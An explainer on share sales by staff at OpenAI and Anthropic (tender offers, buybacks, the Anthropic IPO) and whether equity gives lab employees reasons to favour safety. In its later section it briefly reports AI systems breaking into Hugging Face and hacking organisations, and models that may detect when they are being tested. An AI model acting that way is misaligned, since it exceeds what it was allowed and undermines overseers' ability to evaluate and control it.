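# Tender offers and early share sales at AI labs, and what they do to staff incentives for safety

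## What AI lab staff own and how they can sell it

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best known of the companies ("labs") that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models. Both pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or units that behave much like shares. For nearly all of their history, neither company was listed on a stock market, so staff could not sell their shares on an exchange. As late as October 2026, there was no public market for Anthropic's shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Staff instead relied on secondary sales, in which holders sell existing shares and the company raises no new money. The main form at the labs is the tender offer, in which many holders may sell at one price during a fixed period. Staff have sold billions of dollars of shares through tender offers while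 both companies were still private.

### Why labs pay in equity, and in what form

Granting equity uses no cash up front, which suits companies with very large computing bills, but it is recorded as an expense. Anthropic's expense for equity grants was $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

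Equity also attracts recruits. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, and VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* describes stock as one of the company's key recruiting tools. Anthropic has offered equity for jobs far removed from research, too. In May 2024 it advertised for an administrative assistant to manage calendars and expense claims, and promised a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 plus equity as "a major component of the total compensation".

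One of the three instruments the labs have used is the stock option, a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price. It is worth the gap between that price and the share's current value. Anthropic's early staff got options at very low exercise prices. VCCircle, citing the company's filing, reports that options granted through 2023 and still outstanding at the end of that year had an average exercise price of 52 cents. An option like that is worth almost as much as a share, but one granted shortly before a fall in the share price may be worth nothing.

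A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once the holder has met certain conditions. The holder pays no exercise price, and the unit keeps some value even if the share price drops after the grant.

For years, OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units instead of ordinary RSUs and options. Sherwood News explains that this matched the arrangement for OpenAI's investors, who put money into a for-profit subsidiary and received a claim on its profits. Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, described the units as essentially rights to future profits. Holders did not have to exercise anything to realise the value. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth manager's guide for the company's employees, adds that the gain on a profit unit typically counts as a capital gain, whereas the newer grants, which are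 RSUs, may count as ordinary income. Ordinary income is usually taxed at a higher rate in the United States.

### One grant, from award to cash

A hypothetical employee joins Anthropic in April 2024 and receives 100,000 options with an exercise price of $1.30, which VCCircle gives as the average for that year's grants. She can't use any of them on the day of the award, because they have to vest, which means that she earns them by staying. If they vest evenly over four years, the period that applies to most of the company's RSUs, she has 50,000 vested options by April 2026. If she resigns then, she keeps those, though she may have to exercise them within a set time, and loses the other 50,000.

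She could now exercise all 50,000 options and become a shareholder for $65,000, but she could owe tax before she can sell. For many options, US law treats the gap between the share's value and the exercise price as wages in the year of exercise, whether or not there is a buyer for the share. Anthropic's tender offer that April priced shares at $25.9136 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At that price, she would report about $1.23 million of income without having received any money. Many holders therefore wait for a sale, then exercise and sell together.

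Staff may also have to wait before they can sell. Anthropic planned to open its 2026 offer to current and former employees with at least 12 months' service, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. OpenAI made its staff wait two years. For many who joined after ChatGPT launched, the October 2025 sale was the first chance to cash out, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

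Our employee passes the 12-month test and sells 20,000 shares for $518,272. Exercising the options costs her $26,000, which leaves $492,272 before tax. That money is realized wealth, meaning it no longer depends on how the company does. She still holds 80,000 options, of which 30,000 have vested.

Anthropic's RSUs turn into shares only once the holder has met a service condition and the registration statement for the company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, has taken effect. NDTV Profit reports that by 30 June 2026 Anthropic had recognised no expense for these units because it did not yet consider the IPO condition probable. This suggests that none of them had turned into shares in time for the April sale, however long their holders had served. The double condition helps staff because the tax falls due only around the time they can sell shares. The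 company then commonly sells part of the holder's new shares at once to pay the tax, a practice called sell-to-cover.

### How a tender offer runs

No US statute or rule defines "tender offer", according to JD Supra, although federal securities law regulates such offers closely. *Structuring an Employee Tender Offer Program*, a guide by the law firm Carlton Fields, says that before an offer opens, the company's board must authorise it, check whether existing investors have a right to veto it, and obtain waivers from anyone who holds a right of first refusal over the shares. Eligible staff then receive a document with the terms, the basis for the price, the tax consequences and the risks.

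The company and the buyers agree on the share price, usually based on the latest funding round, and employees can only decide whether to sell and how much. Victor and Woo reported that OpenAI spent several months negotiating one of its early offers. When SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, bought shares from OpenAI staff in late 2024, the price was $210 a share for everyone, according to Fortune (2024).

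Press reports on these prices can mislead because some quote the company's value before a funding round's new money comes in ("pre-money") and others quote it afterwards ("post-money"). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) gave the pre-money figure. The round raised $30 billion, and headlines gave the post-money figure of $380 billion. Because the round added new shares along with the new cash, both figures imply the same price per share, so staff were not selling at a discount.

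The company also decides who may take part and how much each person may sell. OpenAI long capped each employee's sales at $10 million, which frustrated some senior researchers and engineers with far larger holdings. It raised the cap to $30 million for the October 2025 sale.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets a minimum length for the sale window, the period in which staff may sell. Its *Regulation 14E* requires an offer to stay open for at least twenty business days, but an order of 16 April 2026 cut this to ten for some offers (SEC, 2026). For private companies, the shorter period is available only when a company buys its own shares and pays entirely in cash, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Carlton Fields lists further conditions, including that the price be fixed and that any change to it be announced by 9 a.m. on the fifth business day before the offer closes.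 An employee may therefore have two weeks to make perhaps the largest financial decision of her life, and the price may change during the second week.

If holders offer more shares than buyers want, each holder's sale is usually cut by the same proportion. With $6 billion of demand and $9 billion of shares on offer, each holder would sell two thirds of what they offered. According to VestedGrant's *Company-Run Tender Offers*, an anonymous guide, some companies accept a first portion from every holder in full and scale back only the rest. The guide puts payment at five to ten business days after the allocation.

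In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic lined up $5 billion to $6 billion from investors, but holders, who could not be compelled to sell, sold only about $4.66 billion of shares. TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, says that the offer closed on its original terms and that several investors got fewer shares than they had asked for. One possible explanation is that some staff expected a better price after the IPO, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界, which cites the technology publication The Information. Those staff would have been right, since Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share that November, more than three times the April price.

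### Who buys the shares

In the Anthropic sale, outside investors bought the shares. In a buyback, the company buys the shares with its own money. Once a company is listed on a stock exchange, staff can sell to anyone on the exchange.

| | Outside investors buy | The company buys (buyback) | Staff sell after a listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the cash | Investors' funds | The company's own money | Buyers on the exchange |
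| Price | Fixed, usually tied to the latest funding round | Fixed, usually tied to the latest funding round | The market price at the time of sale |
| Shares in outside hands | Same number, new owners | Fewer | Same number, new owners |
| When staff may sell | During the sale window | During the sale window | Once the lock-up and company trading rules allow |
| Example | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, reported August 2026 | Anthropic, from November 2026 |

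OpenAI invited investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank to buy employees' shares in earlier years, then bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees itself in 2026, as Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* reports. Sellers receive the same payment either way, but a buyback uses money the company could have spent on something else. Delaware law, which governs many US companies, permits buybacks only out of surplus, roughly the amount by which a company's net assets exceed its stated capital.

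*Client Insight*, from the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, predicts that the ten-day window will lead more private companies to buy back shares. OpenAI's purchase fits this prediction but is weak evidence for it, because 金融界 reports that preparations for the sale began after the company's March funding round, and the new window dates only from mid-April.

A listing opens a much larger market, but usually not at once, because existing holders commonly sign a lock-up, an agreement that bars them from selling for a set time after the company lists. This keeps insiders from flooding the market in the first weeks of trading, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Anthropic's lock-up lets staff other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35% after the company's annual results. The founders generally wait longer. Most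 staff will afterwards need a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. These plans are meant to reduce the risk that people sell on inside information.

### Why companies allow early sales

For most of Silicon Valley's history, start-up employees waited for an IPO to sell their shares. Mint attributes the rise of tender offers to companies staying private for longer, which left some workers holding fortunes in shares they could not sell for years. Stripe, a payments company, and SpaceX, the rocket maker, ran tender offers before either lab's sales drew much press coverage. According to Carlton Fields, these once occasional sales are becoming a regular part of pay.

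Companies and their advisers most often give retention as the reason for letting staff sell shares. A researcher who cannot sell her shares may seriously consider an offer from a listed rival, whose shares she could sell. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, adds that staff may owe tax on their equity before they can sell any of it to pay the bill. He quotes Javier Avalos, head of the market-data firm Caplight, who says that once employees have been fully vested for a while, a company starts to "feel a lot of pressure to provide liquidity".

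Investors also push for larger share sales. OpenAI said it tripled its per-person cap because investors wanted more shares than the old limit released. A tender offer lets them buy in without the company issuing new shares, and the company still controls the date, the price and the list of sellers. Ken Smythe, who runs a firm that deals in private shares, told The Information that tenders are "just a release valve". They don't replace a public listing, because staff sales bring in no money for computing.

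These reasons concern hiring, tax and finance, but one of the reasons companies pay in equity weighs against early sales. The usual argument is that an employee who owns part of the company will care how it fares years from now, because her wealth rises and falls with it. Her exposure is the amount by which her wealth changes when the company's value changes, and selling a share removes her exposure on that share. The invented employee received $518,272 for her 20,000 shares in April 2026. They would have brought $1.66 million at the November IPO price, and she gets none of the difference. She would also have kept the $518,272 if an accident with one of the company's models had made the shares worthless that summer. She still has exposure through her other 80,000 options. How much a sale matters for safety therefore depends on how much of their stake staff sell, and on whether owning it ever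 gave them a reason to favour caution.

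## What staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs have sold

Early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold about $14 billion of shares privately in the five years to June 2026. The Information estimated this from its own reporting and from PitchBook, a database of private investments. The headline on Wilson's article attributes the whole amount to staff, but the text also mentions investors. Staff seem to have received nearly all of it, since OpenAI's employees got more than $9 billion and Anthropic's two staff sales came to about $5 billion.

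OpenAI spent about $7 billion on a buyback in August 2026, and Anthropic's seven founders sold nearly $2 billion of stock in the company's IPO. Added to the earlier estimate, these sales bring the total to about $23 billion as of late November. That leaves out any stock Anthropic's other employees have sold on the stock exchange since trading began on 19 November.

These sums are very large for private companies. Wilson cites data from Carta, which keeps share records for such companies, showing that their staff sold roughly $1.7 billion of shares in 2025. OpenAI's October 2025 sale alone was almost four times as large, so Carta's figure must exclude OpenAI.

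| Sale | Buyer | Company valuation | Total sold | Sellers | Per-person cap | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | SoftBank | $157 billion | Up to $1.6 billion | About 400 eligible | $10 million | Two years from grant |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic (buyback) | $61.5 billion | Several hundred million dollars | – | 20% of holdings, up to $2 million | Two years' service |
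| OpenAI, mid-2025 | SoftBank | $300 billion | $1 billion | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Outside investors | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Over 600 | $30 million | Two years' service |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Outside investors | $350 billion, pre-money | About $4.66 billion | – | – | 12 months' service |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI (buyback) | $852 billion | About $7 billion | – | – | – |
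| Anthropic's IPO, November 2026 | Buyers in the offering | About $1.5 trillion | $1.96 billion | The seven founders | – | – |

Most of these terms come from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters, and a dash marks a term missing from their accounts. Anthropic's IPO is the exception, because a company has to publish the terms of its IPO and name the holders who sell shares in it.

### OpenAI

The Information counted at least eight OpenAI share sales in the five years to June 2026. Three of them, in December 2024, mid-2025 and October 2025, account for up to $9.2 billion. That is roughly the total The Information says employees received, so the other sales must have been much smaller. Most were probably earlier, when the company was worth far less. According to Mint, the stock of employees who were at OpenAI when it first issued shares seven years ago has risen more than 100-fold.

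In December 2024, SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI shares at the price set by the company's funding round two months earlier. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*, reported that about 400 current and former employees could take part. OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees at the time, so at least four in five could not sell. The eligible shares were worth $2 billion, an average of about $5 million per person. That total exceeded SoftBank's offer, so OpenAI gave priority to current employees, who could each sell up to $10 million.

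SoftBank then bought another $1 billion of shares from OpenAI staff at a valuation of $300 billion. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, reported in mid-August 2025 that this deal had recently closed. By then, OpenAI was discussing a larger sale at $500 billion. If the number of shares barely changed between the two sales, staff who sold at the $300 billion valuation got about 40% less per share than those who sold in October.

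OpenAI's October 2025 sale was much larger than any before it. More than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares. Mint, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that about 75 of them each sold the maximum of $30 million. The planned buyers included SoftBank and two investment firms, Thrive Capital and Dragoneer. OpenAI's existing investors were not eligible to sell. Some sellers also put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which commit money to charity and give the donor a tax deduction that year. Employees therefore parted with more than $6.6 billion of stock around that time.

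Published accounts of this sale disagree on its size and on OpenAI's valuation. Rahmoune (2026), in *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*, puts the sale at nearly $6 billion, close to the planned size that Clark reported two months beforehand. Some accounts value the company at about $400 billion rather than $500 billion, but the higher figure has better support. Bloomberg used it while OpenAI was arranging the sale and again in February 2026, in a report carried by The Business Times. The two reports are not independent, but the second came after the sale, when the terms were final.

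*IPO前再套现*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, wrongly dates OpenAI's $6.6 billion tender offer to October 2024. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that month in a funding round, and the money went to the company. Staff sold the same amount in shares a year later. The wrong date implies that they sold when OpenAI was worth $157 billion, in which case the sale would have been over 4% of the company.

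Reports also give two valuations for the August 2026 buyback. Wilson reported in June that OpenAI was planning a sale at $730 billion, while later reports gave $852 billion. These are the pre-money and post-money valuations from the March 2026 funding round, in which OpenAI raised $122 billion. Staff who sold in August got the same price that investors paid in March.

OpenAI's staff still depend on share sales that the company arranges. The company filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 and had been expected to list later that year. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it delayed the listing to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. OpenAI is now considering listing in 2027, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. Some staff still received cash in 2026 through the August buyback.

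### Anthropic before its listing

Anthropic ran its first buyback in May 2025. Current and former employees with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The dollar cap therefore affected only people with shares worth more than $10 million.

The Decoder, citing The Information, put the expected total at several hundred million dollars. Even $300 million would have required at least 150 sellers when Anthropic had just over 800 employees, so the money was spread fairly widely among its early staff. The Decoder gives the valuation as $61.5 billion and Wilson gives $58 billion, which are probably the post-money and pre-money figures for that March's funding round.

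Anthropic's April 2026 tender offer was more than ten times as large as a $300 million or $400 million buyback. The company also halved the service requirement to 12 months. Holders sold roughly 180 million shares for $4.66 billion. In May, new investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion before their investment, more than two and a half times the valuation used for the tender offer.

The prospectus, the document a company must give investors before an IPO, names some of the insiders who sold shares in April. One was Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which gives the price he received but not how many shares he sold. The article also says he exercised 76,980 options and made $385,285, or about $5 a share. That money must come from some other transaction, because his options had an exercise price of $1.30 and selling the same shares in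 April would have earned him almost $25 each.

### Anthropic's IPO

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026) quotes the company's release, which says that existing stockholders sold 23,648,646 of the 980 million shares on offer. The seven founders each sold 3,378,378 shares: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Their sales add up to the full 23,648,646, so no other staff or investors sold shares in the offering itself.

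Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280.4 million before underwriting costs, or $1.96 billion between the seven of them. They probably each decided to raise $250 million, because the shares were worth almost exactly that at $74, the midpoint of the announced range. The higher final price added about $30 million. Each had held around 240 million shares, so they sold about 1.4% of their holdings.

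The founders' proceeds were a small part of the offering. The IPO's headline size was $81 billion, but the total rose to about $93.5 billion after the banks running it used their right to buy another 147 million shares. About $91.6 billion of that went to the company, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*.

The founders sold at a slightly better price than they could have a week later. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and had fallen to $82.79 by 25 November, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B as Stock Plunge Leaves Investors Facing Brutally Dismal*.

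Other staff could sell on the exchange from the first day, within the limits of the lock-up. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) cites the prospectus for a maximum of 315 million shares, held by directors and officers other than the founders, and by current and former employees and consultants. At the IPO price, those shares were worth about $26 billion, more than staff at both companies had received from all earlier sales combined. Selling a fifth of them would have raised more than the April tender offer did.

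The number of shares staff actually sold is unknown. Investors traded 857 million Anthropic shares on the first day, but trading volume does not show who the sellers were, and the same share can change hands several times in a day. It would therefore be a mistake to add the full $26 billion to the total that staff have cashed out.

### Labs inside listed companies

Staff at some other leading labs, such as Google DeepMind and Meta, do not need a tender offer to sell their shares. Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, have been listed for years and pay staff partly in restricted stock units (RSUs). Once a unit turns into a share, the employee can usually sell it on any day when the company's trading rules allow.

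Suppose an engineer at Meta receives $4 million of RSUs that vest in equal parts every quarter for four years. If the share price stays the same, she can sell $250,000 of stock each quarter, starting in her first year. An engineer who joined OpenAI with a grant of the same size would have had to wait two years before she could sell any, and then until the company next arranged a sale. The engineer at Meta may never hold much vested equity unless she chooses to keep it.

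xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 at $135 a share. Since then its staff have had a public market too, once any lock-up on their shares ends. SpaceX didn't let existing holders sell in the IPO itself. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* presents Anthropic's plan to allow such sales as a break with that example.

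Routine share sales attract much less attention than a tender offer because they have no single date, price or total to report. The lack of headlines about sales at Google DeepMind is therefore not evidence that its researchers have kept more of their stock than OpenAI's have. DeepMind's researchers may well have sold a larger part of their stock over their careers.

The shares also differ in what drives their price. Alphabet's share price depends heavily on search advertising, and SpaceX's depends on rockets and satellite internet. A Google DeepMind researcher who keeps all her shares is therefore much less exposed to the success or failure of the models she works on than an OpenAI employee with the same amount invested, and selling her shares changes that exposure less.

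### Who received the money

The dollar totals have grown mainly because the companies have become more valuable. SoftBank's December 2024 offer was for about 1% of OpenAI, the October 2025 sale covered 1.3%, and the August 2026 buyback covered about 0.8%. In the buyback, staff received over four times what SoftBank had offered, for a slightly smaller part of the company. Anthropic's April 2026 tender offer covered about 1.3% of Anthropic.

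The October 2025 sale is the only one for which reporters have given both the number of sellers and the number who reached the cap. The 75 or so people who sold the maximum, about one in eight of the sellers, received about $2.25 billion, or roughly a third of the money. Under the old $10 million cap, the same people could have sold no more than $750 million, so raising the cap accounts for at least $1.5 billion of the sale.

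The remaining sellers, at least 525 people, shared about $4.35 billion, or roughly $8 million each on average. The sale therefore made many people rich, not just a few executives. But everyone who had joined less than two years earlier got nothing, and they were a large part of the staff because OpenAI was growing so fast.

Anthropic's April tender offer may have been similar, but the number of sellers is unknown. If 1,500 people took part, they received an average of about $3 million each. Individual amounts could have varied widely, because Anthropic's earliest employees had much bigger holdings than people who joined in 2025. Each founder's $280.4 million in November was more than nine times the maximum an OpenAI employee could sell in October 2025.

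More is known about share sales by Anthropic's leaders than by OpenAI's. Directors and senior officers of a listed US company must report their trades on a public Form 4, usually within two business days. Dario Amodei's sale became public this way, as did his remaining holdings of 202.8 million shares and RSUs and another 35.9 million shares in trusts. The rule doesn't cover private companies, so OpenAI's executives don't file these forms. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in court in 2026 that his equity was worth about $30 billion, but that doesn't show whether he has ever sold any. Even if he sold the maximum allowed in October 2025, the sale would have been worth about a thousandth of that amount. Altman has said that he owns no OpenAI shares.

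Some sellers may have worked for a competitor. Goldman pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI before founding Anthropic, appeared to qualify for SoftBank's 2024 offer if they still held OpenAI shares. Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its employees were taking part.

Sales by safety staff are the least documented. The IPO put at least one safety researcher's sale on record, that of Christopher Olah, who is best known for his research into how AI models work internally, a field closely tied to safety. But he sold as a founder, and his holding was far larger than an ordinary researcher's. The totals for the tender offers and buybacks don't separate staff who test models for dangerous behaviour, or advise on whether to release them, from those who build and sell products. It is therefore impossible to tell from these totals whether safety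 staff have cashed out more or less than their colleagues.

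## Whether equity gives staff a reason to favour safety

Staff who own shares can lose money when their company has an accident, or when it holds back a model to prevent one. Which loss is greater depends largely on how much the precaution costs, and a single employee may have little influence over either loss.

### What shares are worth in four outcomes

Consider an employee with $10 million of vested equity in a lab. The percentages in this table are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple.

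| Outcome | What happens | Company's value | Her $10 million becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | Models become far more capable without serious harm | Doubles | $20 million |
| Pause or slower growth | The lab delays training or release for safety reasons | Falls by 20% | $8 million |
| Survivable accident | A model does serious damage, and lawsuits or new regulation follow | Halves | $5 million |
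| Catastrophe | Civilisation collapses or humanity dies out | Irrelevant | Nothing she can use |

An employee whose shares could be worth $20 million has a strong reason to want her lab to succeed safely, but this is different from having a reason to be cautious. If she already believes the models are safe, the money is a reason to go faster.

An employee with $10 million of shares can lose at most that $10 million in an accident she survives, because limited liability means shares cannot fall below zero. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the IPO price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If an accident did $5 trillion of damage, shareholders could lose no more than the $1.1 trillion, and the victims would bear most of the rest. Insurance might not help the victims much. Anthropic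 warned investors that the damages from a "catastrophic AI-related incident" could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Equity therefore gives staff a reason to avoid accidents up to the size that would bankrupt the company, but no extra reason to avoid larger ones.

Cash would be as useless as shares in a catastrophe, so an employee who had sold all their shares the year before would be no better off than one who had kept them. Both already have overwhelming reasons to prevent a catastrophe, starting with their own lives, and owning shares does not add to those reasons.

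Share prices are also a poor guide to this risk. If investors learn that a company has a 10% chance of going bankrupt, they will pay roughly 10% less for its shares, because they could hold cash instead. A 10% chance of human extinction doesn't lower the price in the same way, because the cash would be worthless too. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that one Anthropic employee has publicly put the chance of extinction from AI at more than 10%. The State of AI, a site that covers the industry, points out that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial.

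### The case that equity favours safety

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, even if its own models did no harm. The Associated Press quotes this warning in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, carried by Boston 25 News. An Anthropic employee with shares could therefore lose money because of an accident at OpenAI, which gives her a financial reason to support industry-wide safety standards. Anthropic also told investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

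These warnings are only weak evidence of how much an accident would cost shareholders. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from investors who might later claim they weren't warned. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. Anthropic's list is unusually long, at 93 pages against 38 for SpaceX, but it includes no estimate of how far the share price would fall.

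Dario Amodei has argued that safety also helps sales. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune in 2025 that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can control and understand. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. If he is right, careful work raises the value of staff shares even when no accident would have happened without it.

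This argument is more convincing for faults that customers notice, such as a model that deletes the wrong files, than for dangers that even the developer may miss. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic told investors its models may detect when it is testing them, which limits its ability to assess their safety. Customers are unlikely to pay more for protection against a danger that neither they nor Anthropic can measure.

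Staff who plan to hold their shares for a long time have a further reason for caution. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, but its IPO price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting all staff options and units. Nearly all of that value depends on profits it has yet to earn. If an accident led a government to close Anthropic, the company would never earn those profits, and the shares of an employee who had planned to hold them for ten years would lose almost all their value.

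Someone whose savings are spread across the economy loses money if one lab's accident damages hundreds of other companies, so she has a financial reason to want that lab restrained. A lab employee with most of her wealth in her employer's stock has a much weaker reason to want this. Critics of investing in labs see a moral hazard, because an investor who speaks out against a lab or campaigns for regulation may reduce the value of her own shares, and staff who hold shares face the same conflict.

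### The conflict of interest

Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, made the opposing case in 2024. He was most concerned about the staff who decide whether new models are safe to build and release. Labs pay nearly all of them partly in equity, which would probably lose value if the lab stopped building and releasing models. These staff therefore risk losing large sums by warning that a model is unsafe. Scholl called this an extreme conflict of interest and proposed paying risk evaluators in cash.

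His argument applies even if everyone is honest. Safety tests often produce ambiguous results, and an evaluator has to judge whether a worrying answer was a fluke or a sign of a real problem. If one reading could cost her $2 million, she may find the other more persuasive without noticing why.

Anthropic's governance suggests that the company sees some merit in this concern. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic would have less reason to want trustees without shares if owning shares reliably made people careful.

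One reply to Scholl is that an evaluator's equity makes her warning more credible. Colleagues may take a call to stop more seriously from someone who would lose money by stopping, and they may resent one from an outsider who risks nothing. This helps once the evaluator has spoken up, but it doesn't make her more likely to do so.

#### Do pauses cost shareholders money?

Scholl's argument also assumes that holding back models lowers a lab's value, and statements by Amodei support this. In a November 2026 essay, he wrote that holding back models had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He claimed in the same essay that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that the company sometimes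 accepts such costs but added that sometimes it doesn't. Amodei has an interest in making Anthropic look principled, so his statements alone don't settle how large the costs were.

Anthropic's finances are a stronger reason to expect a long pause to be expensive. According to The Tech Portal, the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion. During a long pause, Anthropic would still owe those payments while rivals with newer models took its customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the IPO filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors.

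On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions and values). Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed up 15.9% at $106.45 (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). An employee with $10 million of stock before the announcement had about $11.6 million by the end of the day.

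The pause may have had little to do with that rise. The shares joined a major MSCI index at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy them, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investment site. The price had already climbed about 11% between 25 November and the last close before the announcement. Nolan adds that unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, which some investors may have taken as good news for the company. The episode is still evidence against the view that even a short pause costs shareholders a lot. It is weak evidence about the effect of a year-long pause, or of one that also stops sales of existing models.

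#### Do accidents cost shareholders money?

The case that equity favours safety has a similar weakness, because the accidents of 2026 did not visibly reduce the labs' value. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several of these accidents. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its systems had hacked three organisations, and Meta and Google later reported similar incidents.

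OpenAI's August buyback still paid staff the March price. By November, the company was reportedly seeking a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That is about 70% above its March valuation. Anthropic's share price more than tripled between its April tender offer and its November IPO.

Both companies were growing quickly, so their shares might have risen further without the incidents. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation was also a target that investors had not yet agreed to. Prospective buyers lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value in the weeks before its IPO, but The Paypers links this to a briefing on the company's finances and a fall in technology shares. The incidents were far milder than an accident that killed people or shut down a power grid. Still, the incidents suggest that staff can't count on every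 safety failure lowering the share price.

### How little one employee's stake can matter

Suppose a pause would remove a 1% chance of an accident that halves the company's value. The employee with $10 million of stock would lose $5 million in the accident, so removing that chance is worth $50,000 to her in expectation. If the pause cuts the company's value by 20%, it costs her $2 million. Her shares then give her 40 times as much reason to oppose the pause as to support it.

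She gains or loses these amounts only if her action decides whether the pause happens. An ordinary engineer might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding it, which reduces the expected benefit to $50 and the expected cost to $2,000. An evaluator whose report could block a release might have a one-in-ten chance, which would make the expected benefit $5,000 and the expected cost $200,000.

The general formula for her expected gain from supporting a pause is:

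*expected gain = d × S × (q × L − c)*

Here *d* is the chance that her action is decisive, *S* is the value of her stake, and *q* is the amount by which the pause reduces the chance of an accident. *L* is the fraction of the company's value that the accident would destroy, and *c* is the fraction that the pause costs. Her stake and influence determine how strong the incentive is, but whether she gains or loses depends only on whether *q × L* is larger than *c*.

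Whether her shares give her a reason to support the pause depends as much on its cost as on the danger. If the pause cost 20% of the company's value, it would have to remove a 40% chance of the accident to give her that reason. If it cost only 1%, removing a 2% chance would be enough.

Many precautions cost far less than a long pause. If a precaution removes a 1% chance of halving the company's value, shareholders gain as long as it costs less than 0.5% of that value, or $7.5 billion at Anthropic's IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion. An extra month of testing that cost $100 million would be far below that limit. The same employee can therefore have a financial reason to support more testing but oppose a long pause.

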